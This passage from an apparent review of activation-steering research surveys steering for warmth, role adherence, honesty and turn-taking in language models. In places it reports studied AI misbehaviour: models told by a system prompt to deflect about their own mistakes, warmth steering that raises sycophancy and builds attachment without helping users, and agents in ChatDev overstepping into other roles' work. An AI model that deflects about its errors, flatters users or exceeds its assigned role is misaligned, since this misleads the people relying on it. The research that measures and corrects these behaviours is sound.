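Steering can also set the trait to a chosen level instead of adding a fixed amount. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) does this by measuring where an activation already lies along the direction and adding only the difference between that value and the target. With a target of 3, the reply to bad news, which starts at 1, would need an addition of 2, and the reply about sledding, which starts at 0, would need 3. This stops an already warm reply from becoming too warm,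 but it makes the reply about sledding as warm as the reply to bad news. Adaptive methods address this problem more directly by steering only when the conversation appears to need it.

### One neuron for keeping a distance

In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (November 2026), Chawla and Dhiman tried to control a social trait with a single neuron. They had Qwen3.5-4B play Sam, someone texting a friend, and aimed to make Sam more guarded.

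The researchers wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For example, the guarded reply to "Can we meet again soon?" suggests maybe next week, and the eager one suggests tomorrow. They ran all 16 replies through the model and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two kinds. They tried several candidates and chose neuron 7515 in layer 9, one of about 295,000 neurons in the model.

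A neuron here is a single number inside a layer, and raising it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Raising a neuron therefore follows the usual steering formula, except that v must be a direction that an individual neuron can produce. At a dose of 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical residual-stream vector at that layer.

Three language models rated the replies for interpersonal distance, from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (keeping the other person at a distance). To check whether any strong change would have the same effect, the researchers also changed three randomly chosen neurons in the same layer.

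| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Random neurons also raised the scores, so some of the apparent distance may come from general disruption, but neuron 7515 had a clearly larger effect according to every rater. Reversing the dose between messages could also make Sam alternate between warm and cool. In 24 planned mood changes, the replies moved in the intended direction 18 to 21 times, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 times for a random neuron.

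The warm setting barely lowered rater A's distance score, from 1.56 without steering to 1.55, because Sam was already eager. Negative doses mostly restored Sam's usual manner after a cool reply.

There is little human evidence. Judgements were available from only one reviewer, who rated many pairs of replies about the same. When the reviewer did see a difference, they usually picked the steered reply as more distant.

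Distance also affected whether Sam answered questions. The unsteered model gave the right answer to 9 times 6 in all three attempts, but at a dose of 0.3 the model gave it only once in three. Some replies at the steered doses were "Who cares about math". Every number the model did give was correct, so the neuron seems to have reduced Sam's willingness to answer without affecting its ability to do arithmetic. STAR's sledding reply shows the same failure, in which the model applies a social manner where it doesn't belong.

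The effect was much weaker without the character. On ordinary assistant tasks, a dose of 0.3 lowered warmth only from 3.28 to 3.06 and barely affected how well the model completed them. The neuron is better described as a control for Sam's manner than for distance in general. Chawla and Dhiman did not compare it with an ordinary steering vector, or with a prompt telling the model that Sam is guarded.

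### Warmth, understanding and agreement

"Empathy" covers several behaviours, and a vector that increases one can reduce another. When Ha and colleagues steered Llama towards asking more questions, its score for questions rose by 0.57 on their two-point scale, but its score for warmth or concern fell by 0.23. They suggest that questions may replace sympathetic sentences in a short reply. Someone who wanted both would need to adjust more than one vector.

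Expressions of feeling are also easier to measure than understanding. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found that directions for shared feeling and for understanding could both be read from three models' activations. Adding the shared-feeling direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised an automatic score by 0.29, about 26% of the natural gap in score between its replies to emotional and neutral messages. The same method covered 8% of the gap in Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in Gemma-2-9b.

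Adding the direction for understanding had no measurable effect, but Jisun shows that the classifier could have missed an improvement. When he gave it 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they reflected the person's situation, it could not reliably tell them apart. He also asked six volunteers to judge replies, but they picked the intentionally warmer one in only 23 of 42 judgements, close to chance, so he did not rely on their views of the steered replies.

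Warmth also overlaps with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Ogasawara and colleagues tested this with pairs of possible answers, recording how often Llama 2 7B Chat favoured the warm or the sycophantic one.

| Steering | Sycophantic answer favoured (%) | Warm answer favoured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth | 51.5 | 30.0 |
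| The same, after separating the two directions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Steering against sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth, and adding a warmth vector restored little of it. The warmth was lost because the two directions overlap. For example, if warmth points along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0.8, 0.6), subtracting one unit of sycophancy also subtracts 0.8 units of warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues used a change of coordinates to separate the two, but the model was still less warm than before any steering. The directions overlapped even though they had written their warm and cold examples to contain the same facts and the same amount of disagreement.

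Changing the weights can have a similar side effect. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models fine-tuned for warmth also became more sycophantic. People seeking advice are worse off with a kinder tone if the answers are less honest.

### Rapport without benefit

The best evidence on how a warmer manner affects people comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They trained a steering vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, which included humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths, producing versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with one version every weekday for four weeks.

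The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five rows are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Yes |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Yes |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Yes |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Yes |
| Helpful | +0.2 | No |
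| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 | No |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 | No |

People liked the warmer versions more, felt better understood and became more attached to them. But they did not find the warmer versions more helpful, and their wellbeing was no better at the end. Moderate steering was the most appealing, while the strongest setting put some people off. The vector was different from STAR's and the model was much larger, but the results show why high ratings for emotional tone can't replace evidence that a conversation helped.

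Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Most evaluations in this field are based on single replies, so they would overestimate how much people keep enjoying the steered manner.

Such steering could create the false rapport that Chebrolu and colleagues warn about. The vector that makes a buyer sound considerate would work equally well for a seller hiding a fault, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that people would feel understood by a system that had become no better at helping them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version of an AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person will want the AI more while liking it less.

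Steering may also be harder for users to notice or resist than a prompt. Kirk and colleagues chose it partly because participants could not easily override it by telling the model to behave differently. This made the experiment cleaner, but in a commercial product, a customer who asked for a plain, businesslike tone might still get feigned friendliness. Chebrolu and colleagues say that responsible use would require behavioural audits and limits on what operators can do, which they leave to future work.

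## Does steering hold up over a long conversation?

Steering can maintain a trait for 20 or 30 turns, but adding the same vector at every token sometimes makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Methods that steer at only some tokens tend to damage the text less. The evidence comes from simulated conversations, and much of it concerns topics, job roles and honesty rather than negotiation or emotional support.

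Steering can hold up in three senses: the model still shows the trait late in the conversation, its replies stay fluent and varied, or the steering still works when a prompt asks for the opposite behaviour. A method can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a model that tells a friend "I'm so sorry you're going through this" ten times in a row is still warm, but its replies are no longer varied. STAR's conversations had at most two steered replies each, too few to test any of the three properly.

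### How steered activations stay in the conversation

A model doesn't reprocess the whole conversation each time it writes a token. At each layer, attention heads turn a token's activation into a key, which determines how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive. The model stores both in its key-value cache, or KV cache. A head's output for a new token is a weighted sum:

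output = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the stored value of earlier token i, and wᵢ is the share of attention that token gets.

If researchers add a vector after layer 15, the keys and values in every later layer change. In the next turn, the model reads the altered keys and values while the program adds the vector again. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe how small changes can build up in this way across layers and tokens until the model is "oversteered". This problem is known as KV-cache contamination.

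As a toy example, suppose steering shifts each reply by 1, and each reply also picks up a fraction c of the previous reply's shift. If c is 0.1, a reply's total shift levels off at about 1.1. If c is 0.9, it passes 6 by the tenth reply and keeps rising towards 10, so a steering strength that suits a single reply could be far too high later in the conversation.

The effects of steering also carry over through the text the model has already written. A model that has just written a warm reply is more likely to write another, and a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely. This would happen even if the program cleared the cache and recomputed it from the text without steering. So a conversation that gets worse over time does not prove that the cache is responsible.

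### Is the cache to blame?

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five topics, such as islands, in 20-turn conversations, keeping the steered cache throughout. The table gives the percentage of replies that a model judge rated as at least partly on topic and at least fairly fluent, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns.

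| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |

With the ordinary vector, the topic persisted but the text fell into repetitive loops. With prompting, the text stayed fluent but the topic faded.

Contrastive Covariance Steering, the researchers' own method, takes the difference between a topic's mean activation and the average across all topics, then removes the parts that lie along directions in which the other topics vary more. The program adds the resulting vector to the model in the same way as the ordinary one, so constant steering doesn't have to ruin a conversation. The ordinary vector may have done worse because it contained more irrelevant material, or because it was too strong from the start. Only 65%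 of the replies steered with it were fluent even in the first three turns.

Xenos and colleagues did not repeat the conversations with a clean cache, but Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested the cache's effect directly in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*. They built vectors for six roles, including a mergers lawyer and a law professor, by taking the difference between a model's activations with and without a prompt assigning the role. In their ordinary steering condition, the vector affected only the reply being written, and the model processed the earlier conversation without it. In another, they kept the cache from the earlier steered replies. Over 30 turns, a model judge rated how well each reply fitted the role on a scale from 0 to 3.

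| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B, turns 1–5 | Qwen2.5-7B, turns 26–30 | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 1–5 | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Steering, clean cache | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Steering, steered cache kept | 2.39 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| Role prompt and steering | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

Keeping the steered cache made no reliable difference to how fast the role faded on either model, though 18 conversations per condition could be too few to detect a small effect. The one hint of a change in the writing is that 23% of Qwen's replies in the last ten turns hit the length limit when the steered cache was kept, compared with 9% when it was clean. But the figure was 35% with the role prompt and no steering.

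These results on trait persistence don't show that steering lasts longer than prompting. On Qwen, the difference in their rates of decline could be due to chance. On Llama, the steered role declined more slowly, but it had less room to fall because only 11% of steered replies fully succeeded in the first turn, compared with 44% of prompted ones. Combining the prompt with the vector worked best on Qwen at first, but that advantage was gone by the end.

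Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the cache's influence more directly, but in long maths solutions rather than dialogue. He added a vector at paragraph breaks to stop a reasoning model from repeatedly checking its work. He then ran 789 finished solutions through the model with and without the vector and compared the probability of each token. The probabilities changed greatly immediately after a steered break. The vector could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and the probabilities of 99.1% of them changed by no more than about a fifth.

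Vitenko steered only 3% to 5% of tokens, which may explain the small effect. This would correspond to a low c in the toy calculation. Contamination is therefore a plausible cause of failure when steering adds a strong vector to every token, but there is little sign of it when steering is sparse or fairly weak.

The effect of a prompt can also fade over a long conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a 100-turn test in which a prompt told a model, only in the first turn, how strongly to express benevolence. The effect gradually drifted towards neutral, slightly faster when the prompt had asked for low benevolence. Repeating the instruction might have prevented this, but it would have given the model more text to process.

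### Taking the steering signal from attention

In *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026), Kang, Liu and colleagues proposed Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering (GCAD), which is meant to make steering behave more like a prompt. They found that ordinary steering of the residual stream gets worse over ten turns, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note.

GCAD takes its signal from what a system prompt contributes to attention. A system prompt is the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, such as "Be supportive". Because a head's output is a sum over earlier tokens, it can be divided into two parts:

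output = Σ wᵢuᵢ over the system prompt + Σ wᵢuᵢ over everything else

The first part is the prompt's contribution, which changes from token to token. It may be large for a word of sympathy and tiny for a comma, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for both. GCAD also has a gate that controls the intervention separately for each token. Where the gate is nearly closed, the model should store almost normal keys and values, leaving less contamination for later turns.

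According to secondary accounts, GCAD improved average coherence drift from −18.6 to −1.9, where a value near zero means that coherence barely fell during the conversation. This would be a large gain in text quality, but it doesn't alone show that the trait persisted, because an unsteered model could also have a drift close to zero.

Belitsky and colleagues change the model's stored keys and values just once, at one token, after the model has processed the prompt. Because they add nothing while the model writes, the effect can't build up the way it can with repeated additions. On reasoning problems, this method usually did better than ordinary steering. In a long conversation, the altered token might lose influence as more text accumulates, much as an early instruction does, but they did not test this.

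### Target and mirror projection

A more direct way to limit steering is to steer only the tokens that seem to need correction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods with adding a fixed vector.

They trained a linear classifier to separate a model's activations for honest and dishonest replies, and another for compassionate and dismissive ones. Each classifier supplies a direction and a boundary. The researchers measure how far an activation h lies along the direction:

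ρ = h · v̂

Here v̂ is the steering direction scaled to a length of 1, and ρ is called the projection. If m is the boundary and s is a chosen target on the good side of it, the three methods are:

- **Fixed vector:** h′ = h + αv, for every token.
- **Target projection:** h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, only if ρ is below m.
- **Mirror projection:** h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂, only if ρ is below m.

Suppose the boundary is 0 and the target is 2. A token at −1 is on the wrong side. Target projection moves it to 2, while mirror projection with a strength of 1 reflects it across the boundary to 1. Neither method changes a token that starts at 1. The table compares both methods with a fixed addition of 2.

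| Starting point | Fixed vector | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed vector pushes the last token further even though it was already on the good side. The other two methods differ mainly in the middle row, where a token just short of the boundary gets a large push from target projection but only a tiny one from mirror projection.

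Both methods pushed much harder in practice than in this example. Herbster and colleagues used mirror strengths of 3 and 4, and at a strength of 4 the token at −1 would move to 7. For honesty, they set the target 36 standard deviations above the average for honest replies. They calculated the standard deviation from whole-reply averages, which vary less than individual tokens, but the target was still far from typical.

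*DIAL* (2026) uses a similar check but moves the activation less. A trained component reads the written instruction and computes a new direction and boundary for each token. If the activation falls short of the boundary, the method moves it just far enough to reach the boundary, then may adjust the activation's length.

### Resisting a bad instruction

To compare their methods, Herbster and colleagues used a system prompt to make a model behave badly in a predictable way. In the honesty test, the model played a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. One version of the prompt told the model to report the mistake truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. The compassion test used prompts that made the model warm or dismissive towards someone in distress.

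The bad prompt gives the researchers a controlled test with a known starting point, and the good prompt shows how well the same model can behave. An operator could delete a bad prompt, so steering is more useful if it also corrects bad behaviour with a less obvious source. These results show that steering can withstand contrary instructions, which is harder than maintaining a trait that nothing opposes.

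The table gives average scores from 0 to 100, with the trait first and coherence second. A model judge scored both. Coherence here mainly means fluency, grammar and logical structure.

| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | Qwen3.6-27B, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
| Bad prompt | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
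| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| Bad prompt, target projection | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

All three methods restored most of the lost compassion. Honesty was harder to restore, especially with mirror projection, which recovered 55% of the gap between the bad and good prompts on Llama and 37% on Qwen. Its average honesty score of 54 on Qwen falls in the range for non-committal avoidance in the judge's rubric. The fixed vector did best on the honesty test with Qwen, so checking each token first doesn't always produce more of the desired trait.

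The scores above come from steering every token, including those in the bad prompt. When the researchers steered only the reply, target projection's honesty score fell from 77 to 42 on Llama and from 66 to 47 on Qwen. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the bad instruction before it starts to write. Those changes then affect the reply through attention to the cache, which is also how contamination can spread.

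### What happens to unrelated abilities

A method that checks tokens should do little when the model's behaviour is already acceptable. Herbster and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama answered correctly at the steering strengths they chose for each trait.

| Method | Steered towards honesty | Steered towards compassion |
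|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Fixed vector | About 69 | About 75 |
| Target projection | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 78.9 | 82.1 |

Target projection did even more damage than the fixed vector in the honesty column. The researchers found that many of Llama's activations for neutral text, such as exam questions, lie near or below the honesty boundary. Target projection moves any token below the boundary to a distant target, even if the text has nothing to do with lying. Mirror projection does less harm because its push depends on the token's distance from the boundary, as in the toy example with the token at −0.1.

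The problem seems to depend on the model. On Qwen, steering towards honesty with target projection lowered the MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, and both projection methods stayed within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score for either trait. Steering towards compassion with the fixed vector still reduced accuracy.

Herbster and colleagues then tested a trait they had not used to develop the methods. They gave Llama a system prompt with instructions to insult people the user mentioned, which lowered its score for non-toxic replies to 19.6, compared with 89.2 for the good prompt. The fixed vector raised the score to 85.0, target projection to 83.1 and mirror projection to 79.0. But at the same strength, the fixed vector made the model much worse at handling ordinary requests. On a separate set of these, a judge preferred the steered answers to unsteered ones only 6% of the time, where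 50% would mean no loss of quality. Both projection methods stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested.

### Five turns of questioning, ten turns of comfort

For longer conversations, the researchers had two copies of the same model talk to each other. One played the assistant, with the bad system prompt and steering, while the other played the user without steering.

In 20 honesty scenarios, the assistant had reason to hide several parts of a failure, and the user asked about a different part in each of five turns. Some scenarios were based on real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In 40 compassion conversations, an overwhelmed user looked for support over ten turns.

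Every steering method raised both traits throughout these conversations, even though the bad prompt remained in place. Responses stayed coherent in the honesty scenarios. In the compassion conversations, coherence declined over the ten turns with the fixed vector but not with either projection method.

Repetition revealed differences that the trait scores missed. Herbster and colleagues measured it in three ways:

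- **Sentence reuse** is the share of sentences that closely match the meaning of a sentence from an earlier turn.
- **Repetition across turns** is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that already appeared in an earlier turn.
- **Repetition within a turn** is the share of such sequences that recur inside one reply.

The first two measures tend to rise in any conversation, because each new reply has more earlier text to match, so the comparison with unsteered conversations is more informative than the rise itself. For both traits, the fixed vector caused the most repetition across turns, followed by target projection and then mirror projection. In the honesty scenarios, mirror projection led to about as much repetition as the good prompt did without steering.

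Within single replies, repetition stayed below 5% in the honesty scenarios for every method. In the compassion conversations, repetition with the fixed vector rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. It rose less with target projection and stayed stable with mirror projection. A judge scoring compassion one reply at a time could give full marks to the same comforting sentence in every turn, but a person in distress would probably soon notice the repetition.

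The projection methods' clearest advantage is therefore text quality. All three methods could sustain the trait, and the fixed vector often restored as much of it as the projection methods did, or more. Mirror projection offers the gentlest correction but recovered the least honesty, so an operator may have to choose between a model that admits more of its mistakes and one that writes better.

These conversations don't test whether steering eases off when it is no longer appropriate. The distressed user remained distressed, so compassion was appropriate in every turn, unlike in the sledding exchange, where STAR was too warm. Checking each token against a compassion boundary might not prevent such mistakes, because a good sentence about sledding could fall on the dismissive side, just as exam questions fell on the dishonest side in Llama. The honesty direction did carry over to Among Us, a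 game of deception between several agents, but lying was part of winning there, so the game doesn't test whether steering eases off either.

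## What changes when more than two parties are involved?

In a conversation between two people, each remark is normally meant for the other person, who usually speaks next. With three or more participants, a model has to work out whom a speaker is addressing and whether to answer at all. It also has to keep to its own role and keep track of several people's beliefs and wishes.

Researchers have steered models to keep to a role, cooperate and tell the truth in groups. No published study appears to have used activations to steer how a model recognises whom a speaker is addressing, or how it takes turns among three or more speakers. Existing experiments also show that making one agent behave better can leave that agent worse off and doesn't always improve the group's result.

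### Who should answer?

When one of two speakers finishes, it is clear whose turn comes next. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) points out that in a larger group several people might take the turn. Waiting for a silence does not solve the problem, because people typically pause longer in the middle of a turn than between turns.

Being addressed is also a matter of degree. A manager may speak to everyone at the table but mainly want an answer from one person. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) found that the more strongly a speaker addressed a listener, the more likely that listener was to speak next.

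An agent should sometimes stay silent even when it knows a useful answer. *When2Speak* (2026) notes that answering could interrupt the conversation or duplicate another participant's role.

The number of mental states to track grows faster than the group. Two negotiators have two beliefs about each other's priorities, while five have 20, because each has one about each of the other four. Many of the experiments on how models represent beliefs used stories with one or two characters, so they don't show whether models can keep this many beliefs distinct.

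Early results on turn-taking were poor. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly predicted the next speaker in three-person conversations 46% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible speakers.

That model is now old, but the difficulty remains. *Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that stand in for someone who misses a meeting. Agents that relied on a prompt alone stayed silent on 51.4% of the occasions when the absent person would have had something to say. The most effective fix was a structured record of the meeting, updated after every turn. Giving the model more of the transcript did not solve the problem.

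### Telling a model how people are related

Some of the missing information is social. When someone at a family dinner says "Dad, pass the salt", a model can identify the addressee only if it knows who the speaker's father is. In *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to state such relationships in the prompt. They used MPDD, a collection of scenes from Chinese television dramas, and Bazinga!, a smaller set from English-language series.

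The models had to name everyone an utterance was addressed to, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. Stating relationships raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the Chinese scenes from 73.2% to 79.5%. The table lists each model's gain in percentage points.

| Model | Chinese scenes | English scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 8.1 |
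| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4 | 3.1 |

All the gains were statistically significant except GPT-5 mini's on the English scenes. On the Chinese scenes, three of the four models gained seven to eight points on utterances that referred to the addressee by a social role. Relationships also helped these models when a speaker mentioned one person while talking to another, but this remained the hardest case for every model.

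Information about relationships still helped after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without this information raised Llama's accuracy on the Chinese scenes from 61% to 81%. Adding relationships, or just each person's relative rank, raised the fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models' accuracy by another 5.9 to 9.1 points across the two collections. Some of what the models learned may be specific to these dramas, because the same characters appear in the training and test scenes.

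The results for turn-taking are less clear. Jin and colleagues assigned the models each listener's identity, one at a time, and asked whether that person could plausibly speak next. The table shows how often the models answered yes for the Chinese scenes, first without and then with relationships in the prompt.

| Model | Actual next speaker (%) | Other listeners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 81 → 85 | 70 → 66 |
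| Qwen3-32B | 68 → 76 | 56 → 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 → 35 | 41 → 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 → 91 | 79 → 81 |

Only GPT-5 mini clearly improved at telling the two groups apart. Qwen and gpt-oss became more likely to answer yes for any listener, and Llama less likely, but none of the three got much better or worse at picking out the right person. Answering yes for another listener is not always a mistake, since several people could reasonably have spoken, but a model that answers yes for almost everyone would speak too often in a group.

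Giving the characters' relationships also improved the replies, raising scores by 0.03 to 0.12 points on a five-point scale in seven of eight comparisons. Giving only relative rank, such as "superior" or "peer", lowered scores as often as it raised them. In one case, a character addressed their mother by name.

These experiments show that a steering vector computed in advance could not supply facts specific to one conversation, such as which speaker is another's mother. The model has to get such facts from the text or from some other record, though steering might make it use them more reliably.

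### Steering the timing of a reply

The closest work on steering turn-taking involves two speakers. *Latent-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026) steered speech models towards five conversational moves: acknowledging, checking, explaining, asking and replying. Its main test used conversations in which one person describes a route and the other draws it on a slightly different map.

A small trained component reads the model's activations after each turn and predicts which move should come next. The program then adds a vector for that move to the activations while the model writes. Across three collections of dialogues, the steered replies made the same move as the human speaker 46.9% of the time, compared with 34.4% without steering and 46.6% after fine-tuning. Describing the predicted move in a prompt instead gave a match rate of 27.6%, lower than without steering.

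Avsian and colleagues also found a direction for ending a turn. They took the average activation for turns after which the other person spoke and subtracted the average for turns after which the same person continued. Varying the strength of this vector changed the average reply from 71 words to 10. The vector may partly control brevity, and it cannot represent who should speak next. This makes no difference with two speakers, because the turn can only pass to the other person.

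Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, studied interruptions in models that can listen and speak at once. They found that one of these models, PersonaPlex, took about 0.6 seconds to switch its internal predictions to a user who cut in. It could therefore miss the first word, which is also the subject, of a question like "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?"

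Researchers took the difference between the model's activations while listening and while speaking, and added it as soon as the interruption began. Correct answers rose from 28% to 45%, and the share of replies that mentioned the first word or a synonym rose from 40% to 72%. In a meeting, the model would first have to decide whether the interruption was meant for it. If two colleagues start talking to each other, the model should do more than listen more closely.

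Researchers have mostly used training to teach models when to speak in a group. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trains a model to produce a special silent token at each turn unless it has a reason to step in. That token would be a convenient target for steering, because a vector that made it less likely would make the model speak more often. But the vector might change only how often the model speaks, as relationships did for Llama, without helping it choose better moments.

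### Keeping agents to their roles

Teams of AI agents often divide work by role. In ChatDev, a system that writes software, separate agents take roles such as chief executive, chief product officer, programmer and code reviewer, each with written instructions. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often do each other's jobs. In one example, a code reviewer wrote a new version of the program, though its instructions were only to comment and suggest changes.

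They call this role overstepping. An agent oversteps if it does work assigned to another role in that role's instructions. Merely discussing the work or suggesting what the other agent should do doesn't count. On 2,000 software tasks run with Qwen2.5-7B, the agents meant to plan and review overstepped far more often than the programmer. The chief executive overstepped in 35.7% of tasks, the product officer in 31.9%, the reviewer in 18.5% and the programmer in 1.4%.

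Their remedy, Dynamic Role Activation Steering (DRAS), has three parts:

1. **A vector for each role.** The researchers measure how adding the role instruction changes the last-token activation, and average this change over many pieces of work.
2. **A linear probe for each role.** They collect replies in which the agent kept to its role and replies in which it overstepped, and train the probe to distinguish their activations.
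3. **A variable strength.** As the agent writes each token, the probe estimates the probability that it is overstepping, and the program scales the vector by that estimate.

This adds one factor, p, to the usual steering formula:

h′ = h + αpv

The program adds αpv, where v is the role vector and p is the probe's probability estimate. For Qwen, α was 1.2. When p is 0.05, the program adds 0.06v, which barely changes the reply. When p is 0.9, it adds 1.08v.

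The researchers trained the probe on finished replies, but it has to work partway through one. In the reviewer example, the probe's estimate began to rise before the reviewer started writing code, which leaves time to prevent the mistake. With DRAS on, the reviewer instead wrote that "The Programmer should add a cultural-fact data source" and left the coding to that agent.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 new software tasks, running ChatDev on Qwen2.5-7B and a similar system, MetaGPT, on Llama-3.1-8B. They steered only the roles that overstepped often, three in ChatDev and two in MetaGPT. The table gives the percentage of tasks with at least one case of overstepping, and a quality score from 0 to 1 for the software ChatDev produced.

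| Method | Overstepping, ChatDev | Overstepping, MetaGPT | Quality, ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt only | 42.67 | 25.33 | 0.755 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.92 | 18.75 | 0.813 |
| Judging and regenerating | 15.25 | 15.33 | 0.811 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 11.50 | 19.33 | 0.830 |
| Role vector at constant strength | 5.92 | 6.75 | 0.821 |
| DRAS | 7.75 | 7.83 | 0.838 |

DRAS prevented overstepping better than every method except constant steering. Constant steering sometimes produced meaningless text when the agent was already keeping to its role, which probably explains its lower quality score. Switching the vector fully on or off at a probability of 0.5 worked less well than scaling it, and agents still overstepped in 9.83% of ChatDev tasks when it was switched this way.

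With DRAS, the team also finished sooner, averaging 211 seconds per ChatDev task instead of 341, and used about a third fewer tokens. Judging and regenerating made tasks slower, because the system had to check each reply and write some of them again.

GPT-4o labelled which replies overstepped, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 96% to 100% of a sample. GPT-4o was also the judge in the judge-and-regenerate method, with almost the same instructions. That should have given the method an advantage on this measure, so its result of 15.25% is a fairly demanding comparison for DRAS.

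The comparison with prompting is less demanding, because the prompt added a general reminder, one example of good behaviour and one example of overstepping. A more specific instruction, such as "never write code, even to illustrate a suggestion", might have worked better. Newer and larger models may also need less help, since overstepping became less common as model size increased.

DRAS strengthens a written role instruction that stays in the prompt in every condition, so the experiment does not show whether the vector could replace the instruction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built role vectors in much the same way and tested them without a role prompt, but in conversations with a single user.

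The quality score measures the team's product, whereas most steering experiments measure only the steered agent. It averages three measures: whether the code is free of unfinished placeholders, whether it runs, and how closely its embedding matches that of the written requirements. A program could score well on all three and still do the wrong thing when used. The 0.008 gain over fine-tuning in ChatDev is also too small to matter much in practice.

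### Cooperation and exploitation

An agent can keep to its role and still work against the others. The iterated prisoner's dilemma is a standard test of cooperation, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used these payoffs, in years of prison per round:

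| Choices | Agent | Opponent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the opponent cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The agent serves less time in that round by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but two cooperators serve much less time than two defectors. The game has only two players, but the conflict between individual and joint interests also arises in larger groups.

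The researchers built steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits from contrasting prompts and applied them to Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, as it played ten-round games. Steering agreeableness had the largest effects. The table gives median rates.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating with an opponent who always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperating again when an opponent stops defecting | 0.00 | 0.75 |
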